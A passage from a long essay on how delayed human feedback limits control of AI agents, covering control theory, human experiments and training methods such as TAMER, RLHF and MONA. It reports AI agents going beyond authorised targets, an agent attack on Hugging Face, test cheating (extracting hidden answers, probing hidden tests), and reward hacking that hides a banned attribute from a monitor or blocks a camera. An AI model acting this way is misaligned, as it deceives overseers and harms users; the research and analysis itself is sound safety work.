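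An imperfect agent may still be good enough for one user. If harmful departures fall from one in 500 actions to one in 100,000 and the rest of the earlier example stays the same, about one action in 6.7 million is a harmful departure that goes uncorrected. A user whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would wait 18 years on average for one. The agent's developer, with a million such users, would see about 150 a day. The lower error rate does not contradict the argument's conclusion, but it could make the problem small enough for most individual users to tolerate.

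Current evidence on departures is mixed. After the incident of July 2026 in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because zero failures in n independent trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 trials.

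METR (2026), an independent tester, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It believes that its prompts can affect the rate, and OpenAI had to approve the publication. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. A user who received such work could easily mistake it for a success, which would greatly delay feedback.

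### Whether greater capability helps or hurts

Wiener expected more capable machines to be harder to control. He compared them to a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome who ended up directing a less intelligent master. The comparison is imperfect because the slave had interests of his own, while the bottle factory did damage without having any interests. A more capable agent might also have noticed that nobody was buying bottles and saved the factory owner.

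A model's capability affects both how many errors it makes and how much harm each one does. If a better model halves the error rate but its user gives it access to things worth three times as much, expected harm rises by half. How much access the user gives the model can therefore matter as much as how much the model improves.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrate this. The company estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. Someone who kept to the shorter tasks would have seen the share of unsuccessful ones fall from 77 to 54 percent. Someone who moved from the shorter tasks in March to the longer ones in October would have seen it fall only to 65 percent. If the shorter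 tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, that person's unsuccessful work per assigned task would have risen from 2.3 hours to 3.9.

Per hour of work handed over, that second user was still better off in October, although each failure was larger. Most failures of this kind are also harmless, since a task can need human help without having damaged anything. The more worrying failures look like successes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so agents often require close supervision.

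Technical ability also seems to improve separately from judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model extensively on work that a program can check, but this is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, and success at doing what a particular user wants is often both.

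The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than the user asked for. This is one commentator's judgment, but an earlier version scored perfectly on OpenAI's test of staying within bounds. His account is therefore a reason not to assume that departures from what the user asked for become rarer with every release.

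Greater capability probably helps a user who keeps giving the agent the same work with the same access. The evidence does not show that error rates are falling fast enough to offset the larger tasks and wider access that capable agents attract. It also provides little information about the rare, irreversible errors that matter most to Wiener's argument, because most of these figures measure task success.

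### Other machines can watch

Wiener pictured one person facing one machine, so he implicitly assumed that nothing faster stands in for the user. This premise is the easiest to attack today, because an automated reviewer (a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place) can check each action before it happens, at any hour.

For a narrow class of actions, a simple rule can keep the user fully in control even when feedback is slow. If a program refuses every payment above $50 and the agent cannot bypass it, no such payment will go through, however slowly the user reacts. The rule works because the user could state in advance exactly what they did not want.

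Most departures are harder to specify. Deciding whether a deletion is a mistake requires knowing which messages this user would want to keep, and a reviewer can be wrong about that just as the agent can. The user will often learn of the reviewer's mistakes as late as they would have learned of the agent's. In the example with 10,000 actions, a reviewer that catches 80 percent of the remaining cases cuts the harm to a fifth, a reduction well worth having. But the user now depends on having given the reviewer the right purpose at the start, so Wiener's advice applies to the reviewer as well.

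### Why a single principal does not escape the argument

All four premises can hold for a single user, who may be too slow to understand an agent, unable to reverse its actions, badly served by it and without anything faster to rely on. The bottle factory has one owner, who never wanted a warehouse full of bottles he could not sell, and no partner or customer had asked for them.

The owner wanted to make money throughout. He wanted maximum production in the spring and regretted it in the autumn, but he would have given a different order in the spring if he had known about the autumn's sales. His regret therefore does not make him in effect two people, like business partners whose wishes can compete and need negotiating.

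A single principal has the advantage of being able to accept a risk on their own behalf. A user may decide that a fast agent is worth losing a few emails a year. That can make an uncorrected departure acceptable to that user, but corrections still take just as long to arrive.

In Wiener's own description of the problem, a person and a much faster machine work towards a common purpose, with incomplete communication about what that purpose is. He called the two agencies "essentially foreign to each other", but his description involves no conflict between people. He added that similar difficulties arise whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

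## Why delayed corrections overshoot

A late correction can itself do harm, in addition to the harm done by the wait. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory lost money by doing nothing for six months. An owner who adjusts production every week can also lose money if his sales figures are months old, because he may cut production after demand has recovered and raise it after demand has fallen. Each decision would have been right when the figures were new. Control theory, the engineering mathematics of keeping a system close to a target, explains when late corrections help and when they make the error grow.

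### How strong a correction can be

In a shower with a long pipe, a turn of the tap changes the water at the shower head only after a delay. A bather who feels cold water keeps turning towards hot, and has turned too far by the time the first warm water arrives. The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

where

- x(t) is the error at time t, here the number of degrees by which the water is too hot (negative if it is too cold);
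- x′(t) is the rate at which the error is changing at that moment;
- τ is the delay between an error and the effect of the response to it;
- k is the strength of the correction, meaning the share of the error that the bather removes per second.

The minus sign means that the correction pushes against the error. The correction can overshoot because its value at time t depends on x(t − τ), the error τ seconds earlier.

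The outcome depends on the product of k and τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives two limits. If kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, a constant starting error shrinks steadily to zero. Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the error swings back and forth, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow without limit. With a delay of ten seconds, the bather can remove up to 3.7 percent of the error per second without causing swings. At 16 percent per second, the temperature swings keep growing.

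*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the upper limit by looking for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. One such swing is x(t) = cos(bt), where b sets its speed. Its rate of change is −b sin(bt), which equals −b cos(bt − π/2). The right-hand side of the equation is −k cos(bt − bτ). The two sides match if k = b and bτ = π/2, so kτ = π/2. The delay is then a quarter of a full swing, which lasts 40 seconds in the shower. The bather's response to the hottest water takes effect just as the temperature passes through the right value, and pushes it on towards cold.

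The lower limit, kτ = 1/e, comes from assuming that the error shrinks without swinging, as e^(−μt) does for some positive rate μ. Substituting this into the equation gives kτ = μτ · e^(−μτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at μτ = 1. If kτ is larger than 1/e, no steady rate of decay satisfies the equation, so the error has to swing.

### A budget corrected from old reports

Most users correct an agent in separate messages, so a version of the equation that moves in steps fits them better. An agent manages the daily advertising budget of a user's online shop and is spending $100 a day too much. Each day the user reads a report with figures from two days before and tells the agent how to change the next day's budget. The error then follows

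x(t + 1) = x(t) − g · x(t − d)

where x(t) is the overspending on day t in hundreds of dollars, d is the age of the report in days, and g is the share of the reported error that the user corrects.

With d = 2 and full correction (g = 1), an error that starts at 1, 1, 1 continues 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7. The first $100 cut removes the error. But the next two reports still describe days before that cut, so the user makes the same cut twice more, leaving the budget $200 too low. When the reports show the shortage, the user overcorrects for that too.

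The swings die out only if g is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.62 for a two-day-old report. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires a much weaker correction. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves that the error settles if g is at most d^d/(d + 1)^(d + 1), and in that range it can also shrink without changing sign. The last column of the table uses the strongest correction that avoids overshoot.

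| Age of report, in days | Error settles if g is below | No overshoot if g is at most | Daily corrections until the error is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 20 |

With a longer delay, the user must make weaker corrections to avoid overshoot, so the error lasts longer. The total overspending is $100 divided by g. A user who avoids overshoot loses $100 with same-day figures, $675 with figures two days old and about $1,490 with figures five days old. A similar trade-off arises in learning algorithms when their feedback is late.

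These limits apply to a user who reacts only to the report. A user who remembered the first $100 cut would know that the next two reports could not yet include it, and would leave the budget alone. The error would then run 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, even with a two-day delay and full correction. The damage from delay therefore depends on whether people keep track of corrections that have not yet shown up in the reports.

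### Operators who move and then wait

People who control a robot arm from a distance often solve this problem without instruction. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell tested how a delay affected the time people needed to do a simple task with a remote arm. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, measurements of performance that do not depend on the delay are enough to predict how long the task will take with it. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell extended the work to complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one.

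Waiting for feedback after each movement removes the cause of overshoot, because the operator bases every new movement on a state that already includes the effects of all the earlier ones. Waiting also slows the task. By a rough calculation, a task that takes 30 seconds without delay will take 54 seconds if it needs eight waits of three seconds each. An operator can save time by making longer movements between waits, but has to make them without seeing their effects as they happen.

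Moving and then pausing to see the result also requires an arm that holds still during the pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people steered a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In the early trials, they too began to move and pause. The researchers wanted to measure continuous control, so they imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent this. An agent that keeps working while its user waits for results puts the user under much the same pressure.

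### Players who forget what they have ordered

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal article 1989), Sterman studied people who could not simply wait. Four players ran a brewery's supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they filled the orders they received and ordered more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brewed it. Deliveries took at least three weeks. A case in stock cost 50 cents a week and an unfilled order cost a dollar, and the players had to keep the total low without talking to each other. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5 and eight from then on.

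That single change set off large swings in every game. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. The swings lasted 21 weeks on average, and factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple, well-tuned ordering rule that used no more information than the players had. These figures come from 11 games with 44 players. Sterman discarded the other 37 of the 48 games in the sample because the players' records contained errors. Results in the discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the figures probably make the players look better than they were.

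Sterman fitted the ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that, on average, players took account of only 34 percent of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds, and one factory player ignored it completely. Deliveries took three weeks, so this player ordered two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row, for a total of twice what was needed, before the first order arrived.

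The 34 percent figure gives an idea of how a typical person might handle the advertising budget. If the user corrected each reported error in full but allowed for only 34 percent of the changes missing from the report, the error would run $0, −$66, −$110, −$72, −$4, $70, $94. These swings fade slowly, which is much better than the growing swings that result from allowing for none of the missing changes, but still much worse than the result of allowing for all of them.

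Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, the majority drew a rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe that demand had been flat after week 5. A user whose instructions make an agent's output swing could easily make the same mistake by concluding that the agent is erratic, and then correct it even harder.

The brewery game had four players, and some of the trouble may have come from not knowing what the others would do. Uncertainty about customers cannot be the whole explanation, because the swings along the chain persisted when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all their players how demand would vary and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. The experiment in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) is closer to the case of one user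 and one agent, because each person managed investment in a simulated economy alone. These players had perfect information and no time limit, but they still produced large cycles, underestimated the delay and failed to allow for investments they had already ordered.

### Fire chiefs who send too much

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used simulated forest fires to study people who had to act while the problem grew. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg separate three sources of delay. Dead time is the wait before the system begins to respond to a decision. The time constant is how long the response takes to work, such as the drive to a fire. Information delay is the wait before the decision maker hears about the result. For a user with an agent, dead time is the wait while the agent finishes its current batch, and information delay is the reason a report is old when the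 user reads it. The two look the same to the user, since in each case nothing seems to happen for a while.

In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each on a map, using eight fire-fighting units. One unit could put out a nearby fire, but a distant fire needed four because it would spread before they arrived. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to distant fires, which was about right, and 3.2 to nearby ones, which was more than three times as many as needed. Being able to move units before a fire started helped them. In a second experiment, students who could not do this did not distinguish between the two types of fire.

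More practice did not end the habit. Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires, told them after each one whether they had chosen well, and showed them the best solution when they had not. The students still did not learn how the delay determined the number of units needed, and tended to send more than the minimum to be safe. This works well enough when there are units to spare. But a user who takes the same approach with an agent might respond to one wrongly deleted file by forbidding all deletions, which prevents a repeat but also stops useful cleanup.

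These students could watch their units travel across the map. According to Brehmer and Nählinder, people in earlier experiments coped with delays they could see by responding quickly and massively, but had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports, which they had to infer. Most of the delay between a user and an agent is hidden in this way, unless the software shows which messages the agent has read and how old its figures are.

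Not every experiment finds that longer delays make people worse at control. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to keep a stock at its target while their actions also affected the disturbance they were correcting for. Performance got worse as this side effect got stronger, but Diehl could not show that its delay mattered. The result does not contradict the equations, because he varied the delay of the side effect and not of the correction itself. But it is a reason not to assume that every delay in a task does equal damage.

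### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

No AI agent took part in any of these experiments. The comparison with agents works best when a user repeatedly adjusts an amount and sees the results late, as with a budget or the strictness of a mail filter. It works badly for commands such as "stop", which have the same effect whether sent once or three times. Yue's three messages could not have overshot even if they had all worked. Repeating "set the budget to $500 a day" also has no further effect, whereas three orders to "cut it by $100" add up. A user can therefore avoid the swings by naming the right amount, but only if they already know it and aren't still finding it by trial and error.

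Unlike a tap or a robot arm, an agent can also hold the budget steady after each change until a report includes that change. This gives the user the benefit of move-and-wait and removes the mismatch in time scales that worried Wiener. The shop keeps advertising in the meantime, while further changes wait. If the user orders a second $100 cut too early, the agent can point out that the report predates the first cut and ask whether the user wants another. To do so, the agent has to know which report the user was reading.

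The agent can also predict the correction and make it before the user does. This removes the delay when the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction creates a new mistake that the user must notice and correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If each wrong decision leads to ten unwanted actions before the user's correction takes effect, there are 1,000 unwanted actions in total. If the agent foresees 80 of the 100 corrections, 200 unwanted actions remain. But if it also changes 5 percent of the 900 good decisions for the worse, the 45 new mistakes add 450, bringing the total to 650. At 10 percent, the new mistakes add 900, and the total of 1,100 is higher than it was without prediction.

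When the agent makes a mistake, it is also likely to mispredict the user's reaction. An agent that misreads the dates in a user's photo archive and swaps the day and month will predict that the user will be satisfied, because it believes the dates are correct. Prediction works better when the agent understands what the user wants and has only received new information, for example that an advertisement has stopped bringing in customers. It cannot replace feedback on whether the agent understands the user, since the agent learns nothing about the user from its own guess.

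An agent that correctly predicts a user's correction can still overshoot when the real correction arrives. For example, the agent may cut a budget by $100 before the user, relying on an old report, orders a $100 cut. If the agent then obeys the order, the budget ends up $100 too low. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise that the order refers to an error it has already fixed.

The same confusion can arise without any prediction, whenever a message refers to something the agent has just done. For example, suppose an agent reorganising a user's files takes a step every 20 seconds and renames the wrong folder at step 12. The user needs 45 seconds to notice this and type "undo that". By then the agent has finished step 14, which made a backup the user wanted. If the agent takes "that" to mean its latest step, it deletes the backup and leaves the folder with the wrong name. The user's judgment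 was correct and the message was clear when they began to type it, but the agent added a second mistake by obeying.

A user can avoid this by naming the object, as in "give the Invoices folder its old name back". Software can help by labeling each message with the number of the step on the screen when the user started typing. If the agent is no longer at that step, it can ask what the user meant. Asking makes most sense if the agent pauses until it has the answer, because the reply takes the user a few more seconds and may otherwise also arrive too late.

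## Training an agent on corrections that arrive late

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Working out which action led to a reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it usually gets harder the later the reward arrives. If a developer attaches a judgment to the wrong step during training, the agent may keep repeating an action that nobody praised or avoiding one that nobody minded, whereas an agent that applies a user's "undo that" to the wrong step makes a mistake that affects only one task.

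### Which action the person meant

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) dealt with short delays in a system named TAMER. A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns from these signals to predict the person's response to each action in each situation, and it takes the action with the best predicted response.

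One of their tests was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer had pressed a key, the car had already done something else. Knox and Stone therefore divided each key press among several recent actions. If an action began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it, its share is

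credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

where f is the probability density of the trainer's reaction time. The credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action.

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a trainer presses the key just as an action ends, the credit is therefore spread evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the keypress.

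| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 37.5% |

The latest action gets no share of the feedback, because nobody reacts that fast. The agent combines the descriptions of the other three actions in these proportions and predicts the trainer's response to the mixture. It then compares that prediction with the key the trainer pressed and adjusts its predictions by a small part of the difference. If the trainer doesn't press a key, the agent learns nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

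Prompt human feedback quickly trained agents to a decent level but was a poor way to reach the highest level. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents that, on average, earned more total reward over runs of 20 attempts than either of two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without a person. Nine others trained agents to play Tetris, which was slow enough for them to judge each move separately. Their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best algorithm without a trainer eventually cleared more than 580,000, but it needed 3,000 games and learned almost nothing in the first 500.

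*Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the idea to the video game Bowling, using a window from 0.28 to 4 seconds before the signal. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents played better than their trainers.

A window of four seconds is still far too short for someone who checks on an agent every few minutes. In the earlier photo archive example, the agent moves a file every two seconds. If the user's complaint could be about anything the agent did between three and eight minutes ago, the blame is spread over 150 moves, and each gets less than 1 percent. This does little harm if the agent made the same mistake in most of them, as it did when it swapped day and month. If only one move was wrong, the other 149 get nearly all the blame. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results for future work.

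When a correction arrives late, the user can remove much of the doubt about which action it refers to by naming the file they are complaining about. But that action may not be the one that caused the problem. If a user points out a wrong total in a report, the cause may be an invoice that the agent misread an hour earlier.

### What delay costs a learner in theory

Suppose the agent always knows which action a judgment refers to, and the judgment is merely late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much a learner loses in that case. They measured the loss as regret:

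regret = total reward of the best fixed strategy − total reward of the learner

The best fixed strategy is the single rule that would have earned the most if the learner had followed it from the start. Nobody knows which rule that is until the end, so a learner nearly always has some regret. A good learner's average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

For example, an agent can file a user's receipts by one of two methods. The first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, but the agent does not have these figures. Each use of the second method produces 0.2 fewer correct filings on average than the first. Over 10,000 receipts, an agent that always used the second method would have a regret of 2,000.

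The cost of delay depends on how the outcomes arise. In the random case, every outcome comes independently from the same fixed odds, so an old result is as informative as a new one. Delay then only adds to the regret. With two methods,

regret with delay ≤ regret limit without delay + Δ × G

where Δ is the difference between the methods, here 0.2, and G is the largest number of results from the worse method that are still outstanding at any one time. For an agent that works steadily, G can't be larger than its exposure. If each result arrives 99 receipts late, the delay adds at most 0.2 × 99, or about 20 misfiled receipts. A standard algorithm called UCB1, which favours methods that have done well or that it has rarely tried, has a guaranteed limit of about 369 in this example without delay. With the delay the limit is about 389.

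The adversarial case makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so they may change in whatever way is worst for the learner. Here delay multiplies the regret. The learner can handle a delay of 99 receipts by running 100 copies of an ordinary algorithm and letting them take turns. Each copy has its result back before its next turn, but it learns from only one receipt in 100. If f(n) is the algorithm's limit on regret after n decisions without delay, and τ is the delay, the new limit is

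(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1))

Suppose f(n) is √n. Over 10,000 receipts, the limit on regret is 100 without the delay. With the delay it is 100 × √100, or 1,000, ten times as much. The agent would have to file a million receipts to bring the average regret per receipt down to its level without the delay.

Joulani and colleagues believed this contrast was correct, but they could only prove that no better method exists for settings where the learner also finds out how the options it did not choose would have done.

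Late feedback adds fairly little regret when a user's wishes stay the same, which is closer to the random case. If those wishes change, the agent may be learning from judgments that no longer apply, which is closer to the adversarial case. Even the random case is too optimistic for agents, for two reasons. The formula leaves out any effect of a choice on later outcomes, but an agent's first step often decides which steps are possible afterwards. Regret also counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not they can be undone, so the extra 20 mistakes are a small problem only if the user can put them right.

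*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) covers repeated games in which several learners respond to one another. When m rounds of feedback are missing, its method counts the newest available feedback m + 1 extra times, in effect guessing that the missing rounds were similar. The upper bound on each learner's regret still grows with the delay. A longer delay also reduces the best step size, which is how strongly a learner reacts to each piece of feedback. Similarly, a user working from old budget reports has to make weaker corrections.

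### A model that answers at once

Developers usually deal with slow human judgment by training a second model to imitate it. This reward model scores the agent's behaviour immediately, and the agent trains on those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach could work for complex behaviour. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would have been too expensive.

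They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. The reward model assigns a number to each moment in a clip, and R is the sum for the whole clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

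If R is 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted chance that a person will choose clip A is 73 percent. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which lowers the prediction to 71 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until its predictions fit the choices people made.

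With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, it learned a good deal on most of seven Atari games but often fell short of the ordinary version. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. These numbers come from small models and simple tasks, so they are a poor guide to how many judgments a modern agent needs.

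A reward model removes the wait for each score, but it reflects only the comparisons people have already made. The important delay is now the time until people judge the agent's newer behaviour and the developer updates the reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without these updates by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The early comparisons had captured only part of good play. Further comparisons during training would have shown people these rallies and let them object.

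### What happens between rounds of labelling

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour similar to what people have judged. As training changes the agent's behaviour, the reward model's scores become partly guesswork. Some scores are too high, and training steers the agent towards the behaviour that earns them. Suppose ten ways of writing a summary are equally good, but the reward model mistakenly gives one of them 8 points and the rest 5. The agent will learn to write summaries in the overrated way. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the work stops improving or gets worse.

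The obvious remedy is to ask people again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round they collected preferences between pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model on those preferences, and trained a small language model against that reward model for 6,000 steps. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges, so the researchers could measure "true" quality at every stage, which would have been impractical with people.

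They measured how far training had moved the language model from its starting point using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign and is zero when they are identical. In the first round, the true score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 and ended below zero. After four rounds, models that restarted from the original in each round kept a positive true score even at that divergence. The reward models had improved because their training data now included the kind of response that earlier reward models had scored too highly. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

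Keeping every old comparison and restarting the language model from its original version in each round both made a large difference. Reward models trained on all the data so far did better than those trained on only the newest round or on a sample of the same size, though training them takes more compute each time. When training instead continued from the latest version of the language model, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Fresh judgments improved the reward model but did not repair the language model. A correction can therefore arrive too late for the current copy of a model, and a developer who has kept an earlier copy is much better off.

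The 6,000 training steps between rounds in this experiment correspond to exposure in a running agent. The simulated judges answered at once and never got tired, so the results show the benefit of more rounds but not the harm from waiting hours for each one. The models were also tiny by current standards and wrote single responses instead of carrying out long tasks. Evidence from 2026 is less direct. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. This shows that much more capable models also find unintended ways to score well, but not how much of that behaviour came from stale reward models.

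### When the outcome takes eight hours

People took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, but judging whether an agent has done a long piece of work properly may mean waiting for it to finish. If a task takes eight hours and each update to the model has to wait for the outcome of the previous one, the model can be updated at most three times a day. At that rate, the 900 judgments used to teach the backflip would take 300 days.

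A developer can run many copies of the agent at once. A hundred copies produce 300 outcomes a day, which makes each update more reliable, but the developer can still make only three updates a day because all the outcomes in a batch describe the same version of the agent. Starting the copies at different times allows more frequent updates, but each outcome then describes an older version of the agent. With eight copies that start an hour apart, an outcome arrives every hour, but the developer has made seven other updates since the copy that produced it began. Those updates may have already fixed the fault that the outcome reveals, and correcting it again at full strength would cause the same kind of overshoot as in the advertising budget.

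People also have to judge the outcomes. If each one takes an hour, one person can judge eight in a working day, and any further copies of the agent produce work that nobody has assessed. This limit disappears when a program can check the result, as with some code, but remains for work whose quality depends on what a particular user wanted.

Each outcome also contains little information about how the agent achieved it. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds takes 960 steps in eight hours, and a verdict of "bad" applies to all of them. TAMER had the same problem on a much smaller scale when it had to divide one key press among three actions. Developers can train on shorter tasks, but then faults that appear only in long ones may never come up in training. Yue's small test mailbox had the same limitation.

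### Judging outcomes, steps or plans

Judging each step as the agent takes it gives earlier and more specific feedback. It also takes a lot of attention. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of 960 steps needs eight hours. An agent can still learn to take early steps that make its later steps look better than they are.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a way to prevent it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow:

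r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. This is how an agent learns to plan ahead, including in ways its developer would not want. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops everything after the first term and adds a forecast:

r(now) + approval

The approval is a training score based on an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, without seeing its results. It does not give the agent permission to act. The agent still learns to take actions that are useful later, but only where the overseer could see why they would be.

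In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test score measured correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1, and the code scores 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, with a total of 2 against 1.6. MONA compares only the test scores, which are equal, so it gives the agent no reason to make the tests easy. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and high scores, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower measured scores but better code.

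The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same figures more doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality to English. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

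In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still hinted at nationality instead of stating it. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment, set in a simple grid world, allowed longer sequences. An agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the block go in. An agent trained with a long enough horizon used one block to obstruct the camera and then collected the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA's one-step horizon did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good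 performance without the cheating.

MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the rewritten text was scored on how that decision turned out. The model again learned to put nationality into the tone of its text, because the fixed copy responded to it. Scoring by outcomes brought the problem back because it rewarded whatever worked, whether or not the overseer would have understood it, even though real outcomes are normally the best evidence of whether a step was good.

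An overseer who must not look at the outcome can judge a step as soon as the agent takes it, instead of waiting eight hours. This reduces feedback latency but not the total work. The method allows the developer to save time by training a reward model on the approvals, but that model's judgments can also go out of date.

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and some of the behaviour it fails to learn is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix.

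MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. An agent can also win approval by telling an overseer what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues mention an opposite approach to that problem, showing overseers a simulated outcome before they judge. An overseer who sees results is harder to flatter but may reward a plan they do not understand. The developer has to decide which mistake is more likely in a given task and keep each step small enough for a person to judge accurately.

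### When careless approvals become training data

All these methods assume that the person's judgment is worth learning from. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this may stop being true once developers use signals from everyday work with agents. A tired user may approve a plan because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training makes the agent more likely to produce smooth explanations, confident summaries, and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely, which makes their later approvals less useful as feedback.

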